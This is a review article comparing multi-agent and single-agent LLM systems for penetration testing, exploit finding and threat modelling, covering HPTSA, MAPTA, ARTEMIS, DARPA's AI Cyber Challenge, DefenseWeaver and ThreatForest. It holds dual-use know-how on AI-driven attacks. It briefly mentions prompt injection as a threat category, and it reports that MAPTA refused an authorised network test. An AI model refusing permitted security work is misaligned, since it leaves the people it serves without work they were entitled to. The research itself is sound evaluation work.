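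The test used 14 real flaws in open-source web software, all made public after GPT-4's training data ended. Zhu and colleagues reproduced them in a closed environment and checked by hand whether each attack had worked. HPTSA succeeded in 18% of single tries and exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five tries. A single agent that knew about the flaw in advance exploited about 1.8 times as many over five tries. Two standard scanning tools exploited nothing. Neither did MetaGPT, a general-purpose agent team, which shows that having several agents isn't enough.

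Zhu and colleagues compared the full team with a single agent given no description and with three reduced versions of the team. They report most results as ratios, so the figures below the first row are approximate.

| Version | One try | Five tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Team without the documents | 9% | 34% |
| Team with general agents instead of specialists | 9% | 21% |
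| Specialists called at random, without the hierarchy | 1% | 7% |
| Single agent without a description | 4% | 21% |

Removing the hierarchy reduced performance the most, so the specialists depended heavily on direction. But the comparison called specialists at random, which is a weak alternative. Sending every specialist to every page on a fixed schedule would have better tested whether the planner's choices mattered.

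Replacing the specialists with general agents cut the five-try result to 21%, the same as for the single agent, so on this measure the hierarchy gave no benefit without specialists. The specialists' advantage came partly from their documents, which a single agent could also have read. The experiments did not include a single agent with all of the team's documents and tools, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from dividing the work and how much from better preparation.

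Repetition also explains some of the team's success. In a run that Zhu and colleagues describe, the manager called three specialists three times each, so one "try" by the team contained nine attempts. The specialist that exploited the first flaw did so on its third attempt. The repeated attempts did not necessarily make the team much more expensive. A run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for the single agent in the group's earlier study, although that agent had descriptions of its targets.

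The sample is also small. With 14 flaws, 42% is about six and 21% is about three. If every flaw had been equally easy for the team, with an 18% chance of success per try, at least one of five tries would have succeeded 63% of the time. The lower result of 42% suggests that the team kept exploiting the same flaws and missing the others. In two of the failures the researchers examined, the vulnerable page was hard to find, and adding specialists does not help if none of them reaches the right page.

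HPTSA's agents did share useful information. In the same run, the manager learned from one specialist's failed attempts that an administration page was worth attention, and it sent the next specialist there. That specialist exploited a flaw on the page. The information helped the team search, but the attack relied on one flaw in one application.

The same was broadly true of the whole test. The specialists covered alternative types of attack, like the branches of an OR node in an attack tree, whereas whole-system reasoning mostly concerns AND nodes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their design suits attacks that need work from several domains together, but they did not test this on their set of 14 flaws.

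### Repeating the search instead

Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for unknown flaws, took a different approach with Project Naptime in 2024. According to Happe, Naptime explored different hypotheses through independent attempts (replication, in the terms used here), with no high-level strategy loop, and used a separate program to check the results. The project later became Big Sleep, and in November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

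Happe also describes an experiment by security researcher Sean Heelan, who asked OpenAI's o3 to look for one class of flaw in part of the Linux kernel. Heelan ran the same request 100 times, and eight runs found a previously unknown flaw. At that rate, at least one of ten independent runs would find it about 57% of the time.

Both projects still divided the system to some extent. The whole kernel would not have fitted into o3's input, so Heelan decided beforehand which code was relevant and explained how it worked.

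More elaborate scaffolds did not always bring large gains. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) introduced an automated system built on GPT-4o and compared it with typing requests into ChatGPT by hand. On three practice machines, both methods completed between 15% and 25% of the steps, with the automated system slightly ahead.

### MAPTA's benchmark score came from one agent

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) presents MAPTA, a system with three roles. A coordinator plans the attack, sandbox agents carry out parts of it, and a validation agent checks each suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Each sandbox agent has a separate record, which keeps the coordinator's record short. But the sandbox agents all work on the same virtual machine, so one can use files or login details that another has saved. This sensibly reduces the information lost between agents,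 because not everything has to go into a message.

MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 web challenges (76.9%) in a benchmark from the security company XBOW. This score is for a single agent, not a team, because David and Gervais explain that they used only the coordinator for these challenges, as the applications were fairly simple. An ordinary coding agent could do about as well. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex, with the same model, solved 70 of the challenges in each of two passes and 81 different challenges across both.

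The full team tested ten popular open-source applications, with access to their source code. It found 19 flaws in six of them, at an average cost of $3.67 per application, and David and Gervais rated 14 of the flaws high or critical. This is practical evidence that a team can find serious flaws cheaply, but it does not show that the team was necessary, because David and Gervais did not run the coordinator alone on the same applications.

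Neither test focused on combinations. Each XBOW challenge contains one specific flaw. The examples from the real applications are mostly errors that an agent could recognise within one program, such as generating secret keys from predictable random numbers.

### Adding memory, messages and planning

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025), presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, examined what such systems lacked. It tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as single agents alongside three modular designs, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, on tasks that ran from scanning a network to moving through it after a break-in. GPT-4 and Claude generally kept track of earlier results better than the plain modular designs, which sometimes lost context between modules and so repeated finished work or failed to pass on what a scan had found.

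Huang and colleagues then made five additions to the modular designs:

- a memory that every module could read
- structured messages between modules
- a check on whether a tool was needed before using it
- planning that could change after a failure
- monitoring of live events on the network

They report that messaging added between 11.8 and 16.2 percentage points to the share of steps completed, and that adaptive planning added between 11 and 27.1. Oddly, for each of the three designs, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. PenHeal, for example, starts at 52.1% and gains 4.2, 11.8, 6.6, 20.3 and 5.0 points.

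Separate measurements of five improvements would rarely produce that total once, let alone three times. The gains look more like the remaining failures divided among five causes. Huang and colleagues may instead have made the additions one after another until each design completed every step, in which case each gain would depend on the order. Either way, the numbers are a poor guide to how much any one addition would help by itself. The failures themselves are plausible, though, and match those that Deng and colleagues found.

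Many of these tasks did require facts from different stages, since the module choosing an attack needed the scanning module's results. But passing a result along a known sequence is easier than noticing that two parts, each safe on its own, are unsafe together. The study did not separately test whether the system could notice such combinations.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Some security work divides much more easily. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams of people entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA announced that the systems had together found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They had also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

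Many systems of this kind rely on fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. Language models can help by writing the code that connects the fuzzer to the program. Happe notes that by November 2024, Google had credited AI with helping its fuzzing service for open-source software find 26 flaws.

Agents can divide this work well because most of the faults are local. A flaw may involve several functions, but one input to one program is often enough to demonstrate it. Agents can search different programs, or different parts of one, without knowing what the others have found. The integrator mainly has to remove duplicate findings. A patch can affect the rest of the program, but automated tests can catch much of the damage.

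A crash also gives the agents a clear sign of success, but many system-level attacks do not. A fuzzer would have found nothing wrong with Amazon's account page in the Honan case. DARPA's totals are strong evidence that AI systems can find and repair flaws inside programs, but they don't show how well the same systems would do on attacks like the one on Honan. The contest also ranked complete systems, so it did not measure whether a team of agents beat a single agent with the same model.

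### ARTEMIS on a university network

The most realistic test of the period took place on a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in use. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten professionals to look for flaws in the network and gave several AI systems the same task. One of these systems was their own agent team, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor that can start any number of sub-agents and a module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

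Participants earned points for each valid finding, with more points for severe or technically difficult ones. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings (82%) were valid. The winner, a human, submitted 13 findings, all valid.

That version used a different mix of models from the single agents it beat. Its supervisor rotated among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its sub-agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The single agents were Codex and CyAgent, the agent from the Cybench study. The places in the table are out of 15, including both people and AI systems.

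| System | Model | Valid findings | Score | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | Five for the supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 7th |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | 11th |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 | 14th |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | 15th |

Three of the systems used GPT-5, so they can be compared without a difference in model. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS did better than both single agents, which is evidence in its favour. But it led Codex by 14.6 points, while the two versions of ARTEMIS were 42 points apart. Each system was run once, so the choice of models, or luck, could have mattered more than the team structure.

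The systems also worked for very different lengths of time. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of work by ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS could continue because it kept a task list and notes, summarised its progress and then started a new session. A single agent could do the same, so separating the effect of persistence from that of teamwork would require a single agent that worked for the full ten hours.

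Two other agent teams, MAPTA and Incalmo, found nothing. MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while it was still exploring the network. On Cybench, where long searches matter less, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, both using GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attributed this difference to chance. They had expected ARTEMIS to offer little benefit on tasks confined to one machine.

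On the large network, ARTEMIS's clearest advantage was that it could follow many leads at once. When a scan found something interesting, the supervisor sent a sub-agent to investigate and carried on, and at one point eight sub-agents were running in parallel. One of the professionals, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it.

ARTEMIS was weaker at following up what it found. The best professionals tended to use one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually submitted it and moved on. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It found each flaw at least once, though it needed the most detailed hint for one of them. The researchers concluded that it had trouble recognising the flaws rather than exploiting them.

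Most of the mixed version's valid findings, such as default passwords, outdated software and files open to anyone, did not require combining facts from several machines. Judging by their titles, two of its submissions claimed that a weakness in one place gave access to others. One was about reaching a database through a shared folder, and the other was about passwords that worked on several systems. The reviewers rejected both, but they accepted a report of reused passwords from the professional who came third, so the network had at least one weakness of this kind.

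## 2024 to 2026: language models asked to write threat models

On the university network, ARTEMIS could test a suspected weakness by trying to exploit it. A threat modeller usually can't, because the system may exist only as a design. The modeller has to work out from a description what an attacker could do, so threat modelling tests whole-system reasoning more directly than attacking a live system does. It is also hard to score, because success can't be confirmed by retrieving a hidden string or breaking into a machine.

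Researchers began asking language models to write threat models because the work takes so much expert time. Methods such as STRIDE require a lot of manual effort and expert knowledge, according to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025) describes two attempts from 2024. In one, Sędkowski gave three models the output of a network scanner and concluded that they detected threats about as well as people do. The other, ThreatModeling-LLM, applied STRIDE to banking systems.

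### From a design to an attack tree

The input can be a written description, a diagram or a program's source code. Most systems first turn it into a list of components and connections, with details such as software versions. A model then lists the threats to each component, often using STRIDE's six categories. Some systems build attack trees afterward.

Designers have to decide how much information to give the model at once. Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned a system that retrieves design documents and earlier threat models from a database, and they warned that retrieving too much could obscure the important details. When they tried the idea with ChatGPT, they got back a question about whether to model the entire system or a single component.

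Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* that early threat modelling often lists individual threats without showing how they join into a path from an entry point to the attacker's goal. Their attack trees for a healthcare assistant separate each attack step from its preconditions, meaning whatever must already have gone wrong for the step to work. To find a path, an analyst has to notice that the result of one attack is the precondition of another.

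### Second-order threats in 5G networks

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested a small version of this skill by asking five models which STRIDE categories applied to each of six known threats to 5G mobile networks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. Each model answered with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with and without a web search, which made four prompting styles. The researchers compared the answers with their own earlier classification, which drew on published research and telecom standards.

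Average accuracy rose from 63% with neither aid to 71% with both. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the reference answer is "yes" for 14 of them.

The models often named the first consequence of an attack and missed what could follow from it. For eavesdropping on a link inside the network, almost every answer correctly listed information disclosure. But an attacker who has recorded the traffic may also be able to replay it, so the reference classification includes spoofing and tampering, which the models nearly always left out. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy call these second-order threats. The models also tended to miss tampering when an attacker links two of a phone's identifiers, and repudiation when an attacker intercepts traffic.

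An attack path is a series of such consequences, so the result suggests that models may struggle to find one. But the test prompt contained only the name of each threat and an instruction to list categories without explaining them, so a model that writes out its reasoning about a full design might do better.

Some of the errors are also debatable. Every model classified an attacker's impersonation of part of the network as spoofing. The reference classification lists only information disclosure, because it is based on the effect on the phone's user. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy accept that their classification may not be the only valid one.

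They and a colleague later repeated the exercise with eight small open models. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 combinations of model and settings. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with a penalty for unusable answers. The best combination scored 68.75%, even though the prompts now described each threat and listed spoofing and tampering as possible consequences of eavesdropping. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

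### Specialist training and job titles

The follow-up study also tested whether extra training on telecom or security texts helps. Four of the eight models had received such training. They did not consistently beat the general models they came from, and a general model got the best score. The security model's top score was 64.71%.

Giving a model a job title may achieve little. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports that, on data tasks unrelated to security, GPT-4o-mini did no better with a professional title than with no role. A tool tied to the role helped only when it constrained how the model worked.

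An agent called an "authentication analyst" is probably not much of a specialist if only its title distinguishes it from the other agents. The specialists in the HPTSA experiments also had documents about their subjects. If splitting the work among three agents helps, the more likely reason is that each agent reads a smaller part of the design more closely.

### How three systems divide the work

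In December 2025, Bandara, Hass and colleagues introduced ASTRIDE, which models threats to applications that contain AI agents. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. Three models that accept images each examine the whole diagram of the application, and a fourth merges their findings. This can correct one model's oversight, but it doesn't divide the design among the models.

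Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 artificial examples. Their evaluation consists of sample outputs and error curves from training, which showed signs of overfitting. One model named a single threat in a diagram before training and three afterwards. Bandara and colleagues call the system accurate, but they give no accuracy score for the merged threat models or for any model working alone.

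DefenseWeaver comes closer to dividing a system among analysts. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a tool for the threat analyses that regulations require of carmakers. An engineer supplies a map of the vehicle's electronics, the possible entry points and a target. An ordinary search program then finds every route to the target that doesn't visit a component twice. For each component on a route, an agent that sees only that component and its direct connections writes a small attack tree. A second agent joins the trees, and a third rates the risk.

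The second agent is an integrator. The first agent wrote each small tree without seeing the others, so the end of one may not match the beginning of the next. If they don't match, the integrator can send a tree back to be rewritten, with information about the neighbouring one.

But it can combine only components that the map connects. The search program discards any component that isn't on a route to the target, so the agents might never read about one that only discloses something useful, as Amazon's account page did.

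DefenseWeaver has the best practical evidence of the three. Testers used its output for components of four real cars to confirm 11 attack paths, which the manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed. One path depended on how two radio technologies in a keyless entry system interacted, one of which the maker had added as a defence. The team of agents found this cross-component attack from a design, with some help from a note about the added radio and its purpose.

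Yang and colleagues also asked seven security professionals to draw attack trees for six systems and to score DefenseWeaver's trees and each other's. DefenseWeaver's trees scored 105% higher than the professionals' for novelty and 44% higher for matching the actual configuration, but only 6% higher for logic. Yang and colleagues argue that simple question-and-answer prompting can't produce complete attack trees. Their evaluation doesn't test this, because it compares DefenseWeaver with people and not with one model given the whole design.

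In *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), one agent first reads an application's source code and summarises its services, login mechanisms and data flows. A second agent lists the threats, 12 for each application in the tests. Each threat then goes to a separate line of agents, which build an attack tree, match its steps to a catalogue of known attacker techniques and suggest countermeasures. The lines run in parallel. Ordinary programs check that each output is complete, and people can correct the results at three points.

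ThreatForest divides the work by stage and by threat rather than by security speciality. Each tree-building agent receives the summary of the whole application, so its tree can span several components. But if the first agent leaves something out of the summary, the later agents don't see it.

Agents working on different threats can't consult each other either. Leo and colleagues give the example of a compromised account role that lets an attacker steal data and gain further privileges. ThreatForest models the role in two trees without connecting them. Its final report shows techniques that several trees share, but an ordinary program writes that report, so a human reader has to work out what the overlap means.

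### One agent with the whole repository

Of the three groups, only Leo and colleagues compared their team of agents with a single agent. It used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could read the same files, but it worked in one conversation and had to produce the threats, trees, techniques and countermeasures in one output. Three language-model raters scored the results for seven sample applications, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them.

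| Average for one application | ThreatForest | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching steps to known techniques (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Countermeasures (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Overall quality (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Attack steps listed | 240 | 87 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

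The single agent did better overall, at about a sixth of the cost. Its largest lead was in matching steps to known techniques. The single agent named the techniques itself, while ThreatForest used a small text-matching program, so this lead has little to do with teamwork. Without that measure, the single agent's lead narrows to about 0.68 to 0.65.

ThreatForest's lead on attack trees is more relevant here, because the trees contain the attack paths. The raters judged, among other things, whether each path progressed logically from first access to final damage. The lead is small, though, and the raters were language models. Leo and colleagues had a model from another family score a sample on the five-grade scale. Its scores were within one grade of the panel's on 97.6% of the judgements, but matched exactly only about half the time.

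ThreatForest's clearest advantage was breadth. It listed nearly three times as many attack steps as the single agent, and its trees were more uniform in depth. Leo and colleagues credit this to the division of work. They may be right, since an agent with one threat to consider can pursue it further. But ThreatForest also wrote almost seven times as much text, and the single agent might have listed more steps if it had been allowed to continue after its first output.

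The budgets weren't matched either, since one ThreatForest run cost almost six times as much as one run of the single agent. Leo and colleagues did not compare ThreatForest with several single-agent runs at the same total cost. It is unclear whether the combined list from those runs would have been longer than ThreatForest's, because they would have repeated many of the same steps.

### The missing test

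No published study appears to have divided a design among a data-flow analyst, an authentication analyst and a cryptography analyst, and then scored the attacks that cross their areas. ThreatForest comes closest to a direct test because it compares its agents with a single agent that uses the same model and sees the whole application. But its agents don't have those specialities, and none of its 16 quality scores separates attacks that cross components from attacks on one component. DefenseWeaver divides the design in a more relevant way, analysing each component separately and using an integrator to combine the results, but it has no single-agent comparison.

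The existing results show that a single agent can write threat descriptions at least as good as a team's, and that a team can find at least some real attacks that depend on several components, but neither result shows whether a single agent or a team would find more of these attacks.

### What the scores reward

A study that did divide the work this way could still give the wrong answer if it measured agreement with an expert's list. Suppose the list contains 18 threats to single components and two system-level attacks, whose paths cross components. A team that finds all 18 threats but neither system-level attack has a recall of 90%, higher than the 70% of a single agent that finds 12 of the threats and both attacks.

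Agreement scores can also reward indiscriminate answers. In the 5G exercise, answering "yes" to all 36 decisions would give an F1 of 56%, above the 52% that the five large models averaged without examples or a web search. One of the small models in the follow-up, with only a billion parameters, came close to doing this. It chose 29 of the 30 categories for the five threats on which it gave a usable answer, and it scored 51.6% even after a penalty for the sixth threat. A model eight times its size, tested under the same conditions, chose 12 of 36 categories and scored 53.9%.

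The opposite problem arises when a system finds something the experts didn't. Yang and colleagues gave DefenseWeaver the design of a drone for which an earlier study had reported two attack paths. It produced both, plus a third that the study hadn't covered but other researchers had discussed. A score based on agreement with the earlier study would have counted the third path as a mistake.

Rating each finding separately, as Leo and colleagues' panel mostly did, avoids that problem but gives little information about what a system missed. Similarly, DefenseWeaver's 11 confirmed paths show that some of its findings were real, but not how many other paths it missed.

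Defenders of broad coverage can reasonably reply that an integrator can't combine facts that nobody reported. On this view, a team should first list as much as possible about every component, and a score that rewards this measures something useful. Nagaraja and Bahsi worked in this order, first compiling a catalogue of threats by applying STRIDE to each element, then building attack trees from it. ThreatForest's 240 steps would give an integrator more to work with than the single agent's 87.

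The reply is right about the order of the work, but a long list of threats may still omit facts that look harmless, such as Amazon's display of card digits in the Honan case. Scoring on precision gives analysts another reason to omit them, because an expert who checked such an entry in isolation would mark it as a false alarm. None of these studies measured whether the agents reported such details.

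## December 2025 to June 2026: controlled comparisons of teams and single agents

Tasks with a known flaw are easier to score than threat models because an agent either proves that the flaw works or it doesn't. From late 2025, several research groups used such tasks to compare teams with single agents, and most matched the model, tools and instructions on both sides more closely than earlier builders had. Teams that divided the work mostly solved no more tasks than a capable single agent, though some were more reliable. Running several copies of the same agent helped more than dividing the work. One group reported a much larger gain for its team, but that team had access to memory of its earlier attempts at the same tasks.

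### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks outside security. They distinguish tasks that present the whole problem at once from interactive tasks, in which an agent has to act, read the result and act again. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems of the first kind, scores can rise steadily as a team grows, reaching 89% with five agents. Scores on interactive tasks don't show the same steady improvement, because the agents spend effort on coordination and pass their mistakes on to one another.

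Hacking is interactive, so this is a reason to doubt that simply adding agents will help much, except where the work divides as easily as it did in DARPA's contest.

Kim and colleagues add that the case for teams is becoming less clear as single models keep longer records, use tools better and become more able to check their own work.

### What a message can lose

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) is about questions whose answers depend on several linked facts, so it is more relevant to system-level attacks than most general research. According to the summary by David and Gervais (2026) in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, some apparent gains from teams disappear when teams and single agents are allowed the same number of thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while working out an answer.

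Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's record, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass to each other. They assume that *M* is computed from *C*, possibly with some randomness. It follows that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. In plain terms, summarising a record can't add information about the answer, and may lose some.

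An agent with the full record can write the team's messages itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done, so the best possible use of the record is at least as accurate as the best possible use of the messages. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent with the full record is "information-theoretically guaranteed to perform at least as well" as the team.

A message between agents can leave out information the integrator needs. Suppose an attack works only if two conditions are both true, and each is independently true half the time. A single agent that has read about both conditions knows whether the attack works. An integrator that is told only about the first knows the attack fails when that condition is false, but has to guess when it is true, so it is wrong a quarter of the time overall. If the message had covered both conditions, the integrator would have known as much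 as the single agent.

### Why a team can still win

The guarantee applies to the best possible use of a record, and real models often use theirs badly. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that confirmed the flaw it needed at step 9, when it found it could open receipts for other people's orders. Although this finding was in its record, the agent then spent six steps on unrelated guesses and captured the flag only at step 22.

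An agent that knows less can therefore do better. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from XBow-Comp, a hacking agent that can start helpers. On one hard challenge, the main agent identified the type of flaw and then handed the attack to a helper with a fresh record. The helper succeeded, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its not having to read everything the main agent had already tried. This is one case, explained afterwards from the logs, but it shows how a short message can work better than a long record without contradicting the theorem.

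The theorem also does not account for the work of drawing conclusions. A large number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it could save the recipient years of calculation. Similarly, an agent that has worked out how a complicated login procedure behaves can save its teammates work by telling them.

A more basic limit is that the theorem assumes *M* comes from *C*. Agents in a hacking task choose what to look at, so if three agents explore three parts of a network, their messages may contain facts that a single agent never had time to discover.

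Teams and single agents also use different numbers of tokens per step. A single agent usually rereads its whole record at every step, so later steps use more tokens. In Peng and colleagues' illustration, two consecutive steps use about 21,000 tokens early in a task and 81,000 later. A team whose members keep short records can take more steps with the same number of tokens.

The inequality is therefore a good reason to ask what a team's messages leave out, but it can't predict which side will win.

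### Three copies against a divided team

David and Gervais, who also built MAPTA, ran the most direct comparison of team structures in security. They used 20 small programs, ten web services and ten written in C, each with one planted flaw. Five designs attacked every program with each of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), once with access to the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs, or 120 per design. A run counted as a success only if the agent named the right type of flaw and an automatic check confirmed the attack.

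The single agent listed the flaws it suspected and tested them in order until one worked. The replicated design ran three such agents separately and kept the best result. In the voting design, three agents each voted for one suspected flaw, and the system tested the winner, then the runner-up if necessary. The central design had a planner that listed suspected flaws, a specialist that tested only the top one, and a validator that checked any success. The hybrid design tested a planner's top suspected flaw and one alternative.

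| Design | Suspicions it could test | Success | Average cost of a run | Median time to a proven flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One full list | 50.8% | 2.9 cents | 53 seconds |
| Three independent copies | Three full lists | 64.2% | 9.2 cents | 112 seconds |
| Voting | Up to two | 45.8% | 9.7 cents | 98 seconds |
| Central planner | One | 36.7% | 4.2 cents | 111 seconds |
| Hybrid | Two | 51.7% | 8.0 cents | 169 seconds |

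(The cost of a run is the reported cost per proven flaw multiplied by the success rate.)

Replication performed best, at about three times the single agent's cost per run. The central team performed worst and still cost more than the single agent. This result may not count against dividing the work, because the central team had only one guess, while the single agent could work through a list. The central team might have done much better if its specialist had tested a whole list.

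None of the designs assigned different parts of the program to different agents. The central team divided the job by stage, into planning, testing and checking. David and Gervais acknowledge that some of the roles differ mainly in name, and that a validator can't redirect its team to a different flaw.

The paper describes the budgets as matched because every run had the same limits, but the designs spent very different amounts within those limits. Testing whether three copies are the best use of the extra money would have required a comparison with a single agent that kept working until it had spent three times as much.

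Replication helped most when the agents couldn't see the source code, raising success from 33.3% to 53.3%. With the source code, it raised success only from 68.3% to 75%. This may be because agents without the code have to guess where to look, and different copies could guess differently.

### Why three copies did not reach 88%

If the three copies had succeeded or failed independently, each with the single agent's 50.8% chance, at least one would have succeeded in

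1 − (1 − 0.508)³ ≈ 88%

of the runs. The actual figure was 64.2%.

The results for individual programs explain most of the gap. Each program appeared with and without its source code, which gives 40 settings. Each setting had 15 runs in total across the designs and models. In 11 settings every run succeeded, and in another 11 every run failed, so extra copies made no difference in these 22.

In the remaining 18 settings, the single agent succeeded in 28 of its 54 runs (52%) and the three copies in 44 of 54 (81%), compared with the 89% that the formula predicts. So when success was neither certain nor hopeless, the three copies did nearly as well as independent attempts would. The earlier prediction of 88% was too high mainly because it treated every task as equally hard.

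The 11 hopeless settings were also the best opportunity for a divided team to do something a single agent could not, but no team succeeded in any of them. In four of the C programs, agents often identified the right type of flaw from the source code (in 49 runs) but never proved it. Renaming the roles or voting on suspicions was unlikely to help them prove it.

The study provides very little evidence about whole-system reasoning, because the programs are only 15 to 44 lines long and have one flaw each. One agent can easily read an entire program, and an attack can't combine several flaws. David and Gervais also made two targets with more than 10,000 lines each, mostly to distract the agents, but these also have only one flaw each.

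### More reliable, but on no more tasks

Bouchari and colleagues added roles one at a time to see what each contributed. They chose 30 web challenges from XBOW's benchmark, covering 14 types of flaw, and solved each one by hand so they could tell where an agent went wrong. They began with a single agent, then added an evaluator, which could block an action and request a better one. Finally, they added a planner, which explored the site first and wrote a plan for the other two.

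Each design attempted every challenge three times with GPT-5. For comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted each challenge once with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Design | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Challenges solved every time | Average cost | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 12 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With an evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 14 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
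| With an evaluator and a planner | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 16 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | (one try each) | $1.26 | 4.7 minutes |

The roles made the system more reliable but didn't increase the number of challenges it could solve. The single agent averaged about 15 successes per run and the full team nearly 18, but with three tries each, they solved the same number. Running each design only once might therefore have wrongly suggested that the team could find flaws that the single agent couldn't.

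The full team was also cheaper, which is unusual in these comparisons. A single agent that was making no progress tended to keep going until it reached the 50-step limit, while the full team often gave up earlier. But the team took almost three times as long. The improvement from 45 to 53 successful runs is modest and comes from a few challenges, so repeating the experiment could change its size.

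Although Claude Code tied at 19, it probably performed better, because it had only one try at each challenge. The GPT-5 designs averaged between 15 and 18 on a single try, and Claude Code might well have solved more with two further tries. It also used a different model, so the comparison can't show whether its design was better. Claude Code can start sub-agents but rarely did, so here it was closer to a single agent than to a team.

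The single agent's failures again clustered on particular challenges. An agent that succeeds half the time would solve about 26 of the 30 challenges at least once in three tries if every try were independent and every challenge equally hard, but the single agent solved 19.

Some of these failures were unrelated to the number of agents. Several challenges required a web browser, which the agents lacked. Others required sending requests at almost exactly the same moment, but Bouchari and colleagues' designs could do only one thing at a time. Claude Code could have used parallel sub-agents for this, but it didn't identify the need.

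The failures on business logic are more relevant to system-level attacks, because these challenges involve abusing the way an application's steps fit together. The agent has to understand what the application is supposed to do, but both the full team and Claude Code mostly looked for standard technical errors. The planner identified the type of flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and its team solved 19 of those. Neither the team nor Claude Code recognised the flaw in the other seven, so having a planner did not help there.

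### Fifteen systems on the same challenges

Peng and colleagues compared complete systems instead of versions of one design. They ran 13 open-source hacking systems and two ordinary coding agents twice on each of 22 XBOW challenges, all with the same DeepSeek model. Harder challenges earned more points, and the maximum was 130. More than 15 people then spent over four months reading the logs.

Two teams, CTFSOLVER and LuaN1ao, scored highest, with 88 and 83 points. XBow-Comp, a single agent, and another team tied for third with 77. The two ordinary coding agents, given only a short prompt and a terminal, scored 72 and 69, more than nine of the 13 specialised systems. The teams' scores ranged from 18 to 88, so how well a team worked mattered much more than whether a system was a team.

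CTFSOLVER's agents hardly needed to communicate. One agent explored the website and suggested possible flaws, then several identical agents investigated different suggestions in parallel until one succeeded. Peng and colleagues consider this more like running independent single agents than close teamwork. Giving each copy a different suggestion may make the copies less likely to overlook the same things than in plain replication.

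In weaker teams, agents often lost information or worked against each other. The three planners in one system, H-Pentest, sometimes gave conflicting advice. In another system, the attacking agent reported so little about its failures that the planner kept assigning it nearly the same task. LuaN1ao avoided much of this with a shared record of tasks and of how its findings were related, which every agent could read and change.

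XBow-Comp and CyberStrike count as single agents here because their second agents never ran in the main experiment. When Peng and colleagues gave XBow-Comp a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, it used its helper agents on a few of the harder challenges.

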